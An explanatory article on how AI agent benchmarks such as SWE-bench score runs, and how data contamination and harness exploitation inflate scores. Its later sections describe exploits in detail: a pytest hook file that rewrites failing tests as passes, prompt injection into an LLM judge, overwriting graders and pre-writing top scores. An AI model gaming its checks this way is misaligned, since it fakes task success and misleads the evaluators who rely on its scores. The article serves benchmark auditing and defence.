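# Harness exploitation and data contamination as threats to AI agent leaderboards

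## How an agent benchmark turns a run into a score

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or browse the web over many steps instead of giving a single reply. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic check of whether each attempt succeeded. A leaderboard ranks agents by the share of tasks they pass. Companies quote these scores when they release models, and buyers and investors rely on them.

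Data contamination and harness exploitation can both raise a benchmark score without any gain in the skill the benchmark should measure. Data contamination means that a model's training data contains benchmark tasks, their answers or close variants of them. Harness exploitation means gaining credit without doing the task, through a weakness in how the benchmark isolates or grades runs. Contamination is the older concern, but harness exploitation became hard to ignore in 2026, when Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. The easiest way to see where each problem enters is to follow one task from start to finish.

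### One bug, from issue to leaderboard

SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is probably the most widely cited coding benchmark for agents. Its tasks come from GitHub, where open-source projects keep their code. Users file issues to report bugs or request features, and developers propose fixes as pull requests, which the project's maintainers can merge into the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the fixes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

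Some SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. Those 500 make up SWE-bench Verified, and scores on it became a standard figure in model releases, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

One of the 500 tasks concerns Django, a framework for building websites. The issue is titled "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None". This function checks logins, and it was querying the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The developers fixed this by adding two lines that make the function return immediately if the username or password is missing. That merged fix is the task's *gold patch*. The general term for a task's reference solution is *gold answer*.

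The agent receives the text of the issue and the whole repository as it stood just before the fix. It does not receive the gold patch or the tests the developers wrote for it. In the simplest common setup, which the SWE-bench team uses to compare models, a small program called mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. The model writes a command, such as a search for "authenticate". The program runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. Software like this, which gives a model tools, instructions and memory, is called an *agent scaffold*. The full record of the agent's steps is its *trajectory*, or transcript. Trajectories can be long. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, the top-ranked agent averages almost ten minutes and more than a million tokens (word fragments) per task. The run ends when the agent submits a patch, a text listing the lines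 to remove and the lines to add.

The *evaluation harness* is the software that sets up each task, runs the agent, collects its output and grades it. For a submitted patch, the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues describe goes like this:

1. Reset a copy of the repository to its state before the fix, and install it.
2. Add the developers' tests, which the agent has never seen.
3. Apply the agent's patch. If it does not fit, repair its formatting and try again. If it still does not fit, the task scores zero.
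4. Run the test files and save what they print to a log.
5. Read the log and record, for every test, whether it passed.

All this now happens inside a Docker container, an isolated software environment that behaves the same on any machine. The maintainers can also check that the setup works by running the gold patches through the same steps, according to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*.

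The *grader* is the part of the harness that decides whether a run passes or fails. It uses two lists of tests for each task. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests, which programmers call regression tests, already passed on the old code and must still pass after the change. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and in the original procedure a test missing from the log counts as a failure. So a Django patch that stops the needless query but breaks ordinary logins gets the same score as an empty patch. The grader doesn't compare the patch with the gold patch, so any change that passes the tests counts, including solutions the developers never thought of.

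The score is the number of resolved tasks divided by the total number of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so each resolved task adds 0.2 percentage points. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full SWE-bench. On September 1, 2026, the leader on the Vals AI board, Claude Opus 5, had resolved 485 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 97.00%, three more than the runner-up. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have so little room to improve.

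### Which harness?

The word "harness" is confusing because people use it for two different pieces of software. In SWE-bench's documentation, it means the software that runs the tests. On the Vals AI leaderboard, a column headed "Harness" lists agent scaffolds. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the "evaluation harness" from the "agent harness", while Wang and colleagues use the word both ways in one paper. In "harness exploitation", the word means the evaluation harness.

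A leaderboard entry measures a model and a scaffold together, so the choice of scaffold affects the score. Vals AI lists GPT 5.5 at 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and at 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report a much larger gap for an older model, DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored 33% with their tools after its developer had reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Differences of that size can occur without contamination or exploitation.

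Other agent benchmarks have the same parts. In SWE-bench Pro, the agent writes patches for longer software tasks, according to AISBench's *SWE-Bench Pro User Guide*. Terminal-Bench consists of technical jobs such as building the Linux kernel from source. WebArena tests work in a web browser, and OSWorld tests the use of a whole desktop computer. Both have graders that inspect the state of the system after the run, for example whether an order exists in a shop's database. GAIA tests general assistance rather than a single field.

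### From "80% passed" to "can fix most bugs"

Suppose an agent passes 80% of SWE-bench Verified. Developers fixed those bugs years ago, so a reader wants to conclude something broader, that the agent can fix most bugs of this kind, including ones no one has reported yet. *Validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the skill the benchmark should measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to assess tests of things they could not verify directly, such as personality (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025).

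Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the structure of such a conclusion as

M ∧ A → I

where M is the measurement, I the inference that someone wants to draw from it, and A the assumptions that connect them. Without A, the score is a fact about one dataset and little more. For SWE-bench Verified the measurement is

M = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₅₀₀) / 500

with gᵢ equal to 1 if the grader passes task i and 0 if it does not. The reader cares about a different quantity, p, the chance that the agent would really fix a new bug from the same source. To get from M to p, let dᵢ be 1 if the agent really did task i. Moving from the g's to the d's requires that a pass means that the agent did the task. Moving from the average of the d's to p requires, among other things, that the task was new to the model, just as the next bug will be.

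Data contamination violates the assumption that the tasks are new to the model. A model that memorised the two-line Django fix during training can reproduce it. The tests pass and the login code is correctly fixed, so gᵢ and dᵢ are both 1. But the pass is weak evidence that the model can fix the next bug, whose fix no one has written. Harness exploitation lets an agent pass without doing the task. The grader records a pass while the needless database query is still there, so gᵢ is 1 and dᵢ is 0. This makes the score misleading even if the bug is completely new to the model.

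Freiesleben and Zezulka also set three conditions for a score to represent performance on unseen cases: the test data must be independent of the model, the cases must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. They accept that weaker versions of these conditions can suffice. Some dependence between model and test data need not invalidate the inference, though it can widen the margin of error considerably. If the 500 tasks were independent draws, sampling alone would give an 80% score a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.

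The SWE-bench Verified tasks are not quite independent samples, and they cover a narrow range of bugs. According to Brand and Denain, nearly half come from Django and more than 80% from just five projects. Around 90% are fixes that an experienced engineer could finish within an hour. A score of 80%, obtained without exploits or contamination, would therefore support a claim about small, well-described repairs in popular Python projects, but not about large redesigns of a company's private code.

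It also takes some care to say what "did the task" means. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a human or a machine had produced them. They would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure already allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency, which was considerable: they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had in fact merged. Their reasons ran from untidy code to a failure to solve the problem at all. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what they can do. Still, half is a lot, and neither memorised answers nor exploits are needed to explain it. Passing the tests is simply a lower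 bar than satisfying a maintainer. (Graders err in the other direction too, as when OpenAI found tests that reject correct fixes.)

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, use two slightly different conditions. Outcome validity means that a positive result truly indicates success, which matches the assumption that a pass means a finished task. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill in question. Task validity also requires keeping the gold answer out of the agent's reach during the run, a requirement that fits less neatly under the two assumptions above.

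### Why agents strain the link between passing and doing

On a multiple-choice test, a model returns a letter and a program compares it with the answer key. The model may be right by luck or from memory, but nothing it writes can change the key or the comparison. This design nearly guarantees that a passing answer is correct, so the main doubt is whether the model had seen the question before.

Agent benchmarks are hard to get right, according to Zhu and colleagues, because agents need a working environment and tools, and because they submit things like code and edited files, which are much harder to check than a multiple-choice answer. In SWE-bench, the submission is itself software. The harness runs it in the same container as the tests, and the grader then relies on text output from that container. According to a comment in the current grading code, reproduced in SWE-bench's *Harness API*,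 a patch can print its own "PASSED" lines. To guard against this, the grader now checks the log against the exit status, a number that the test command returns when it finishes. If the exit status indicates an error but the log shows no failed test, the task does not count as resolved.

An agent that can read and change files may have access to whatever the harness has left in its workspace. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise benchmark builders to clear out old data before each task and to isolate agents fully from the reference results. Internet access adds to the risk. SWE-bench's gold patches are public, so an agent with a connection might find the fix instead of working it out.

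NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in late 2025 that gaming is a particularly acute problem in agent evaluations because running code gives an agent many ways to reach a result that nobody intended. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that what an agent can inspect, call and change is part of the measurement, and that a score supports a claim about a skill only if the whole setup keeps that skill necessary for success. Good tasks and a sensible metric do not guarantee this.

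NIST is explicit that, for the validity of a measurement, what matters is whether the evaluator's intent was violated, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. The benchmark τ-bench provides an example. Its agents handle customer requests such as changes to airline bookings, and some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The agent should recognise these and refuse. Zhu and colleagues ran a trivial agent that returned nothing for every request, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

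## Data contamination: answers met in training

Data contamination can raise a score even when the harness works perfectly, because it happens earlier, when a model is trained on a task, its answer, or a close variant of either. Close variants are hard to define, since a text can help with a task without looking much like it.

### From exact copies to release notes

The clearest case of contamination is a verbatim copy of a test item in the training data. For the Django login bug, this would be the issue text together with the two-line fix. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training text an exact duplicate if it contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting.

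A paraphrase of a test item can help a model as much as an exact copy. Spiesberger and colleagues define a semantic duplicate as a text that shares the underlying logic of a test item, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. In the published training data of the model Olmo 3, the researchers found another function that does the same job with different variable names and a different algorithm.

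Related facts can help too. Release notes often name a project's new functions and parameters, and sometimes such a name is the only information an agent lacks. General familiarity with a project, such as knowing where its files are and what its classes are called, is less directly related to the answer but also helps. Whether this familiarity should count as contamination is debatable, since a developer who has worked on Django for years has the same advantage and nobody would call that cheating. But if a score is supposed to predict how an agent will do on a company's private code, familiarity with Django makes the prediction too optimistic.

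### How answers get into training data

AI developers train on public code, including the kind of projects SWE-bench draws from. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) points out that the training data of LLaMA, PaLM and Codex includes GitHub repositories. Every recent copy of Django includes the fix for the login bug, unless later changes have replaced it. Web crawls can also add the issue, its discussion and the benchmark itself, which has been public since late 2023, to the training data.

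Contamination can also occur in later training stages. In fine-tuning, developers train a model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. These tasks need an automatic check, so they closely resemble benchmark tasks, and benchmark tasks can slip in among them. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

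The same could happen with coding agents. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) turned GitHub issues with merged fixes into 21,336 tasks with automatic tests and released them as training material. The release includes the 294 tasks that make up their benchmark, so a developer who trains on the whole collection without removing those tasks has trained on the benchmark.

Contamination can happen without bad intent. Developers do filter their data, but mostly by looking for shared strings of text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-4, for example, looked for 50-character matches. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on confirmed semantic duplicates, and the best one removed 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.87% of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and 0.57% for MBPP. Yet about 76% of the CodeForces problems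 and every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. Developers now also rephrase existing texts on a large scale to produce more training data, which probably makes such duplicates more common.

### OpenAI's memory probe

The best-known evidence of contamination in an agent benchmark is the audit of SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI published in February 2026. It began with GPT-5.2's suspicious success on 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible.

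In one of these, another Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did add the parameter in version 4.1. OpenAI concludes that the model knew the release notes, which was enough for it to anticipate the parameter even if it had never seen the gold patch.

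OpenAI then checked every task in the benchmark for memorised answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns it could change its instructions and questions, and write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn a judging model labelled how much new, task-specific information had come out, on a scale from "none" to "strong". Another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in the strong cases, and people reviewed the ones that OpenAI published.

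All three models reproduced parts of tasks or fixes:

- **GPT-5.2** received the ID of the Django login task and part of its title, and produced the two lines of the gold patch.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** received the ID of a task from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and a short description of the issue. It named the file and function and quoted a code comment word for word, along with the four lines of code beneath it.
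- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task ID. It described a bug in how Django checks usernames and gave the corrected pattern, with the right line numbers.

The Gemini example is the most convincing, because the prompt contained almost nothing to work from. The Claude example is weaker, because the lines Claude quoted are the old code, which the fix deletes, so the model could have learned them from any earlier copy of Astropy. GPT-5.2's answer has a flaw that OpenAI does not mention. The model put the two lines at the top of the function, while the gold patch puts them after a step that looks for the username under other labels, such as "email". The patch GPT-5.2 recalled would therefore reject valid logins on sites that use such a label. An agent working on the real task would still have had to notice this and move the lines.

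OpenAI established that the models had memorised material from "certain tasks", but it did not say how many or measure the effect on scores. Its probe was also much more likely to draw out memorised material than a normal run, because GPT-5 had the answer and 15 turns to elicit it, while an agent on SWE-bench gets only the issue. OpenAI adds that models which have seen a problem in training are more likely to pass its underspecified tests, which check for things the task description leaves out, but it gives no figures for this. Its conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure in training may be right, but it goes further than the published evidence.

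In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted the Verified tasks on which models showed signs of leakage. They revealed each issue to a model in rounds, starting with the task ID and a few general statements, and gave it no access to the code. After each round, human experts checked whether the model's answer contained specific details that the prompt had not yet revealed. Every model tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18% (at least 90 tasks). The lower figure is safer because naming the right file was enough to count towards the 65%, and a model that knows the project well might guess it.

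OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its contamination probe found fewer and milder cases and recovered no complete gold patch. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken. Anthropic kept using these benchmarks but, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), screened them for signs of memorisation and excluded flagged problems from its headline figures for Claude Opus 4.7.

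### How much does memory help an agent?

Resolving a task takes more than reciting a patch from memory. The agent has to find the right place in a large repository, edit the code and usually run it to see whether the change works. Remembering the patch could save the agent most of that effort, or it could add nothing to what the agent would have found by reading the code.

Liang and colleagues tested the first step, finding the right place, by asking ten models which file needed fixing. The models were given the project's name and the text of the issue, but no code. According to the paper's chart, OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, 69% of other SWE-bench tasks, 59% of mostly newer issues from the same projects and 55% of issues from seven other popular Python projects, such as NumPy. The gap was similar after removing issues that mention the file outright,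 with 70% on Verified and 47% on the other projects.

The drop from 76% to 59% matters most, because general knowledge of the projects should help with both old and new issues. But the newer issues may be harder to place for other reasons, such as changes to the code since the model's training.

The researchers also deleted the functions that each fix had changed and asked models to write them again. On Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude 4 Opus's versions matched the developers' code, compared with 18.2% on the newer issues. Both experiments measure what models remember rather than how many tasks an agent resolves.

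Chen and colleagues ran agents on SWE-bench Verified twice, once as usual and once with the repository disguised. For the disguised run, they reworded the issue, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote code near the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. A program translated the names in the agent's commands back to the originals before running them, so the bug and the tests stayed the same. All four models did worse in the disguised run.

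| Model | Original | Disguised | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

The Gemini model's score fell the most, partly because it ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, the researchers also tested each change separately. Rewording the issue lowered scores by at most 2 points, while renaming lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4. These agents seem to depend much more on knowing the code than on recognising the issue.

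Agents also took more actions in the disguised repositories. DeepSeek's model went from 46 actions per task to 100, and more than 80% of the extra actions were spent exploring the code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same patch, so familiarity with the original repository had saved it a lot of work without changing its score.

Good names help any reader, so disguising a repository may simply make it harder to read. To check, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but not very strongly, because they tested only one model and 17.27% is only 19 tasks. If the disguise had hurt as much in proportion as it did on Verified, the model would have lost four or five tasks, and random variation could easily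 hide a loss that small. The 6 to 14 points are therefore a reasonable estimate of how much familiarity with these repositories helped these models, but they may include some harm from the disguise itself. They also don't show how much of the benefit came from remembering the fixes.

### Adding known doses of test data

Outsiders rarely know what data a commercial model was trained on, or how often that data was repeated. Some researchers have therefore trained or fine-tuned their own models with measured amounts of test data.

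Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch on data that included questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Their largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, scored 52% on 10,000 questions kept out of training. It scored 68% on questions that had appeared four times in its training data, 82% on those that had appeared 12 times and 95% on those that had appeared 144 times.

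These models were trained only briefly by current standards, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and longer training made the effect fade. When Bordt and colleagues trained a small model on 15 times as much text, 12 copies of a question no longer made a detectable difference. They also added four copies of test questions partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier and larger open model. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports the same pattern, except that the effect of 144 copies never quite disappeared.

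Forgetting probably protects coding benchmarks less than these results suggest. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for examples that recurred throughout training, and code from a project as popular as Django is likely to recur in this way. Answers that enter during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning are also followed by less training in which they could be forgotten.

However, picking an answer from a short list takes little memory, while an agent has to write a patch. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that require a written solution. The researchers trained models of up to 344 million parameters on data with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Up to 10 copies had very little effect, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. The models had only memorized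 the text, because scores fell back to the level of uncontaminated models when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Long solutions were also harder to reproduce than short ones. An agent is therefore unlikely to recite a whole trajectory from memory, but many SWE-bench fixes are short, including the two-line Django fix.

Spiesberger and colleagues got a different result with larger models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned three of them on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworked versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the *other* half than models fine-tuned on clean data, though for Olmo 3 part of that gap came from the clean model getting worse. Schaeffer and colleagues had used identical copies, which encourage memorisation. Varied versions with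 worked-out reasoning seem to teach a model how this type of question works, which also helps it on the rest of the benchmark. A developer who removes every memorised question may therefore still report an inflated score.

Contamination can also raise scores less than training on much more clean data. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. It averaged 53.3% with 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks, and 61.2% with 1.2 million clean examples alone.

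In these experiments, a few copies can raise a score by anywhere from zero to more than 15 points, depending on the size of the model, the type of task and the training that follows. Because the effect varies so much and none of the experiments involved a coding agent, they can't be used to estimate the effect on SWE-bench scores.

### When does exposure change the score?

The argument from "the model has seen the answer" to "the score is inflated" needs some steps in between. The model must have retained the answer, and it must make use of it during the run. It must also be the case that the model would otherwise have failed. Let gᵢ again be the agent's result on task i (1 or 0), and let hᵢ be the result that the same agent would have got without any exposure to the answers. The inflation due to contamination is then

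((g₁ − h₁) + (g₂ − h₂) + … + (g₅₀₀ − h₅₀₀)) / 500

A task adds to this sum only if the agent passed it and would have failed it without exposure. OpenAI's probe is evidence that models retained some answers, but it provides no information about hᵢ.

A capable agent might still have passed without seeing the answers in training, and in some cases exposure made no difference. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, estimates that 52% of the question-answering benchmark Natural Questions was contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score, though it estimates large gains on two other benchmarks, PiQA and HellaSwag. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) recounts a similar early argument from SWE-bench's creators, who found that older issues were no easier for models than newer ones. That finding is weak evidence today because the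 best model at the time resolved only about 2% of the tasks, which left very few successes that memorization could have explained.

Newer benchmarks strengthen the objection. The 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE are unpublished changes to real projects, and agents work on them offline. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available credit, although the reference solutions typically run to hundreds of lines. Comparing that figure with SWE-bench Verified scores would not show how much contamination inflates the Verified scores, because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose their tasks for difficulty and give partial credit. The result does show that leading agents can do demanding work without a memorised answer. Most Verified tasks are much smaller repairs, so these agents would probably pass many of them without having seen the answers in training.

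*SWE Atlas*, another coding benchmark, compared agents' successful patches with the gold patches and found too little overlap for verbatim copying. But an agent can remember what a fix does and write it differently. In the `edit_only` task, the one detail that mattered was a parameter name, which would hardly affect a comparison of whole patches.

That task is also the best reply to the objection. If the tests require a name that appears in neither the issue nor the code, even a very good agent can only guess it without exposure, so hᵢ is almost certainly 0 and the result depends on memory.

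Models may have met the answers to quite a few tasks in training. OpenAI's reviewers judged 82 SWE-bench Verified tasks to be extremely difficult or impossible because of flaws in their tests or descriptions. Claude Opus 5, the leader on the Vals AI board, failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. If the reviewers were right, it is hard to see how skill alone could explain those passes. The model may have memorized the answers, but it may also be good at guessing the names the developers used, or the reviewers may have been too pessimistic. It could also have found some of the answers during the run.

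## Harness exploitation: credit for tasks that were not done

Harness exploitation is easier to test for than contamination. A researcher can write an agent that makes no attempt at the tasks, run it through the benchmark's own software and check its score. Measuring how much contamination adds to a commercial model's score is hard, because nobody outside the company can retrain the model without the suspect data.

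In spring 2026, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, ran an "exploit agent" on eight influential agent benchmarks. It solved no tasks but scored about 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. Hao Wang, a PhD student, led the work with Qiuyang Mang, Alvin Cheung, Koushik Sen and Dawn Song. Buntz (2026) reported the results in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, published in the trade magazine R&D World on April 22.

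In May the group published a longer study, which presents BenchJack, a program that automatically searches benchmarks for such exploits. The study covers ten benchmarks but leaves out GAIA, one of the original eight. This time the exploit for OSWorld gained credit for all 369 of its tasks.

### Ruling out memory and skill

A perfect score from an idle agent would mean little if the researchers had edited the grader beforehand, or if the agent had memorised the answers. Wang and colleagues therefore set rules for what counts as an exploit:

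- The run has to start from the benchmark's official entry point, the same command that anyone would use for a real evaluation.
- Nobody may change the benchmark's files before the run starts. Any tampering has to happen through the agent's own actions during the run.
- The exploit may use only information that a model could see and actions that a model could take.
- The agent may not use memorised answers or download files, and it may not gain its score from a doctored agent scaffold.

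Where a benchmark comes with a working scaffold, the exploit keeps the scaffold and replaces the language model with a short script that returns prepared replies. The script has no training data to contaminate, and it cannot repair software or book flights. If it scores 100%, the whole score comes from weaknesses in the harness.

The ban on memorised answers still matters because a language model wrote the scripts. BenchJack runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could have put a gold patch it remembered into a prepared reply. The rules also ban doctored scaffolds, which excludes cheating by the people who submit leaderboard entries.

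Two of the ten exploits fit these rules poorly. MLE-bench consists of machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, and it makes its hidden test sets by splitting Kaggle's data with a fixed random seed. The exploit downloads the original data, repeats the split and submits the true labels, although the rules forbid downloads. On WebArena, a language model judges some answers, and the exploit's script replies in place of that judge and marks them correct. A real agent can't control the judge this way, and the paper doesn't report how many tasks depended on it. The exploits still reached near-perfect scores on seven of the other eight benchmarks.

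### A configuration file that turns failures into passes

The exploit for SWE-bench Verified is one of the simplest. Before grading, the harness restores the test files that the developers changed, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. But it restores only those files, and it leaves in place any new file the agent has created.

Many Python projects run their tests with pytest. When pytest starts, it looks for a configuration file named `conftest.py` and loads it automatically. Developers use this file for tasks such as preparing test data. It can also contain *hooks*, functions that pytest calls at set moments, such as just before it records a test's result.

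On a task from such a project, the exploit works like this:

1. The agent ignores the bug. It submits a patch that adds one configuration file to the project's top folder, with a hook inside.
2. The harness applies the patch in the container where the tests will run, and restores the listed test files. The new file isn't on the list, so it stays.
3. Pytest starts, finds the file and loads it.
4. The fail-to-pass test runs on the unrepaired code and fails.
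5. Before pytest records the failure, the hook changes the result to "passed" and deletes the error message.
6. Pytest writes the false result to the log. The grader reads the log, finds a pass for every test on its two lists and counts the task as resolved.

The flaw is in the harness, which treats the log as an accurate record of the test results even though the agent's code was running in the same process. Pytest itself works as its developers intended. The exit-status check in SWE-bench's current grading code would probably not help, because pytest computes its exit status from the same altered results.

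The file is nine lines long and contains nothing specific to any bug, so an agent can submit the same patch for every task. Wang and colleagues report that it gained credit on all 500. That total is a little puzzling because nearly half of the tasks come from Django, which uses its own test program instead of pytest. The paper does not explain how a pytest hook could change Django's results, so the exploit may do more than the paper describes.

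### Eight kinds of flaw

To guide the search for exploits, Wang and colleagues went through reported cases of models gaming benchmarks and sorted the causes into eight classes.

- **Isolation failure:** the agent and the harness share an environment. In Terminal-Bench, an agent can replace the download tool that the harness later uses to install its test program, so that the harness installs a fake one.
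- **Answers shipped with the test:** the agent can reach the gold answers during the run. NetArena, a benchmark of network administration, keeps 5,000 questions and their answers in its public code repository.
- **Remote code execution:** the harness runs text from the agent as if it were code. One part of AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks, does this with the agent's final answer, so an "answer" can rewrite the grader.
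- **Prompt injection:** a language model acts as judge, and the agent's answer can contain instructions to it. WebArena pastes the answer straight into the judge's prompt, where a line claiming that the rubric requires a verdict of "correct" can look like part of the instructions.
- **Weak string matching:** the grader compares texts too loosely. Many WebArena tasks accept any reply that contains the right answer somewhere, so a reply listing every number from 0 to 999 covers all questions with a small number as the answer.
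- **Evaluation logic gaps:** the grading code skips a check or gives credit by default. In FieldWorkArena, a benchmark of field work tasks, a checking function awards full marks if the last message came from the assistant, whatever the message says.
- **Trusting untrusted output:** the grader takes its result from something the agent could have written. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long coding tasks, stores the score in a folder that is open to the agent, so the agent can put a top score there in advance.
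- **Excessive permissions:** the agent has more access than the task requires. An AgentBench container runs with full administrator rights and a connection to the host's container software, so an attack on the grader could spread to the entire machine.

The last class rarely breaks a benchmark by itself, but it makes the other flaws more dangerous. The classes also overlap. Wang and colleagues use the SWE-bench configuration file as their example of isolation failure, yet their results table lists that benchmark's main flaw as trust in untrusted output. Both descriptions are accurate, so counts per class are only rough.

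It is debatable whether copying a shipped answer belongs on the same list as forging a test result. An agent that copies a gold answer submits a correct result, whereas the SWE-bench exploit leaves the bug in place.

### How BenchJack finds an exploit

A person can check a benchmark for these flaws, but new benchmarks appear every month and each has its own harness. BenchJack uses a coding agent to do this in three stages.

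In the first stage, *reconnaissance*, the agent reads the benchmark's code to find how an evaluation starts, where the grading functions and gold answers are, and what environment the tested agent works in. It looks above all for *trust boundaries*, the points where something the tested agent controls flows into the grader. It also lists every task.

The next step is the *flaw scan*. The agent checks for each of the eight classes and must support every finding with evidence, including the file and line number. It also records each flaw's severity and the tasks it affects. Conventional code scanners help with mechanical checks, such as searching for Python's `eval` function to find places where a grader might run an agent's text as code. They are less useful for finding prompt injection and logic gaps, which requires understanding what the grading code is meant to do.

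In the third stage, *exploit construction*, the agent combines some of the flaws into a working attack and runs it. It looks at the tasks where the attack failed, improves the attack and tries again. A separate validation step checks the attack against the rules and records only the tasks that the attack passed.

This last stage makes the results convincing. Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to verify that a reported flaw is real but easy to verify a score. A coding agent can misread a grader and report a flaw that isn't there, but it is unlikely to be wrong about a run that ended with 500 passes out of 500. The *hack rate*, the share of tasks on which the exploit gains credit without solving them, is therefore more reliable than the number of flaws.

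### Near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks

BenchJack produced a working exploit for every benchmark in the study.

| Benchmark | Tasks credited | What the exploit does |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | Adds a configuration file that changes test results |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | In most cases, overwrites the program that reads the test results |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | Writes a top score in advance and replaces the program that runs the scoring script |
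| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | Makes the harness install a fake test program |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | Runs code on the grading machine, or plants the files that the grader looks for |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | Opens the file with the gold answers in the browser, and stands in for the judge |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | Replaces the function that checks answers |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | Reconstructs the hidden labels from public data |
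| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | Replaces the test programs and writes the result itself |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | Replaces the function that compares answers |

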